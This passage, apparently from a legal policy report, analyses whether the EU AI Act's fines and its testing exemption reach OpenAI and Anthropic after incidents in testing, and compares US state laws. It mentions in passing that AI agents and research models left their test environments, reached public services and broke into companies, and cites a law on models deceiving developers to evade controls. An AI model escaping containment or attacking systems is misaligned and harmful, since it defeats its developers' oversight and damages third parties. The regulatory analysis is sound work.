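### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the rule. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

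maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the rule uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is a smaller share of current turnover for companies that grow fast. If the €20 billion company's turnover had tripled to €60 billion by the time of the decision, €600 million would be 1% of its current turnover.

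Before it can fine a company, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. It must also take into account commitments the company made under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Negligence might be easier to show here than in most cases because the companies have published so much about their own mistakes. These include OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert and Anthropic's reliance largely on one layer of defence.

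The known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, however, took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines. Both companies already had duties under the Act, but they could argue that the Commission can't punish them for that period. It would have a simpler case over anything that happened later, such as an incomplete or misleading answer to one of its requests, which is a separate ground for a fine.

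### The argument that the Act doesn't cover tests

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The incidents at both companies happened during tests. On a plain reading, the Commission has no case if the company had not yet released the model.

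Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying adds that a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Since the duties to assess risk and report incidents fall on providers, a model that its maker never releases may trigger none of them. Zhang calls this a loophole left by lawmakers who were thinking of finished models.

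The exclusion also covers companies' commercial research, because the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends it to "product-oriented research, testing and development". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act was "product legislation" and that experts did not agree on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release.

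### The argument that a failed risk assessment still counts

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The best support for this is that Article 55 lists "development" as a source of risk separately from sale and use. Lawmakers would have had little reason to do that if a company's duties began only when it sold a model. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run.

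Article 55 also requires providers to attack their own models to find weaknesses. ExploitGym and Irregular's exercises were tests of roughly this sort. It would be odd for a law to require dangerous tests without regulating whether companies run them safely. A company could answer that the Act leaves safety during tests to other laws, since Article 2(8) requires research to comply with EU law in general.

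The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might apply here because Anthropic's models were connected to the real internet. But the Act uses this phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic thought it was running a simulation. A court would have to decide whether the phrase includes real-world tests that a company runs unintentionally.

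Another argument concerns whether the Act covers models that a company uses only in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal use, but models with systemic risk don't qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house fall outside the Act.

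*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, and the objections to them. According to a summary by Pistillo's employer, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, the Act may cover a model that staff already use for their work, but it does not cover training and experiments before any deployment. This interpretation helps the Commission regulate a company's in-house tools, but not a model that has only been tested.

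### Which models the exemption protects

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all tests alike. The Act's exclusion for testing applies only before a model reaches the market, so whether it covers a given test depends on what the company had already done with the model.

| Situation | How well the exemption protects the company |
|---|---|
| It tests a model already on sale in the EU | Badly, since the model is already on the market |
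| It tests an early version of a model that it later sells | Well during the test, but it must have assessed the risks by the time of sale |
| Its staff use the model for their work, but it doesn't sell the model | Unclear, especially if the model has systemic risk |
| It tests a research model that it never sells or uses | Best of all |

OpenAI's case may include both the first and last of these situations. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU when the tests ran, the wording of the exclusion does not cover its part in the incident. The exclusion is much more likely to cover the research model that caused most of the damage. Anthropic's incidents also involved both commercial and research models.

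The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over the commercial models, if their release dates fit, and a weak one over the research models. It could still argue that a company's risk assessment for the models it sells should have covered how it tests all its models. The wording on development gives this argument some support, but no court has ruled on it.

If the companies' reading is accepted, the Act will place the weakest limits on some of the most dangerous systems, because developers run unreleased models with fewer safeguards than released ones. That is a good reason to amend the law, but it doesn't settle what the current text means.

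According to Soares, the Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Act required a report about a test, it must apply to at least some tests.

### What the Commission can find out and enforce

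The Commission has depended heavily on the companies for information. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the public and the AI Office, and Anthropic published its incidents after reviewing its own records. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed the earliest of these for about six months, so no regulator could have received a prompt report of it. Formal requests help because a company now risks a fine for a false answer, but officials have to know enough to ask the right questions.

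The AI Office is also small. Of its 140 staff members, 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU would seek bids to expand its capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, and aimed to have the added capacity running by 2027. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and expertise.

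OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the Commission can't send inspectors into an American data centre as it might into a European one. Its main leverage is access to the EU market. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, which would be a serious threat to a provider whose model has millions of European customers. But the model involved was a research model with no customers, so the threat had no force, and OpenAI had stopped using it by 25 July. Pandit similarly said that a provider can answer that it has shut a model down and moved to another.

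The Commission may also have to show a connection to Europe, which would explain why it asked whether the breaches affected EU organisations. A serious incident requires actual harm, so a European victim would greatly strengthen a case for failing to report one. The duty to assess risk, however, covers possible risks at EU level. An agent that can break into companies in one country could presumably do the same in another, so the Commission might succeed on that duty without a European victim.

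Gori drew a comparison with the Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on faulty products, which lets a manufacturer defend itself by saying it lost control of a product unwillingly. With AI, he said, it is unclear whether it is enough for a company to say it didn't want the harm to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent the harm. The second approach fits the Act's test of negligence better. OpenAI and Anthropic plainly didn't want their models to attack anyone, so an investigation would have to focus on the barriers, checks and alerts they had in place.

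### American law after the same incidents

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, and Congress has not passed the bill to ban superintelligence. Zhang observes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But under the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, prosecutors would probably have to show that a person or company intended the access. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline.

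Some states have gone further, including California, whose law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery. Most of the incidents it lists involve death or injury, but one is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody would not clearly qualify. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the European maximum.

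Huxiu reports that SB 53 counts further training towards the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, and that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act lists development among the activities it regulates. The main disclosure duties in these laws still begin at deployment. Before then, the states rely on developers' assessments of the risks of internal use and on yearly outside audits. Explicitly covering internal use avoids part of the dispute in Europe, but a yearly audit could easily come months after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

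State officials have also used powers that don't depend on any AI law. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked for information, while Alabama legally demanded it with a subpoena.
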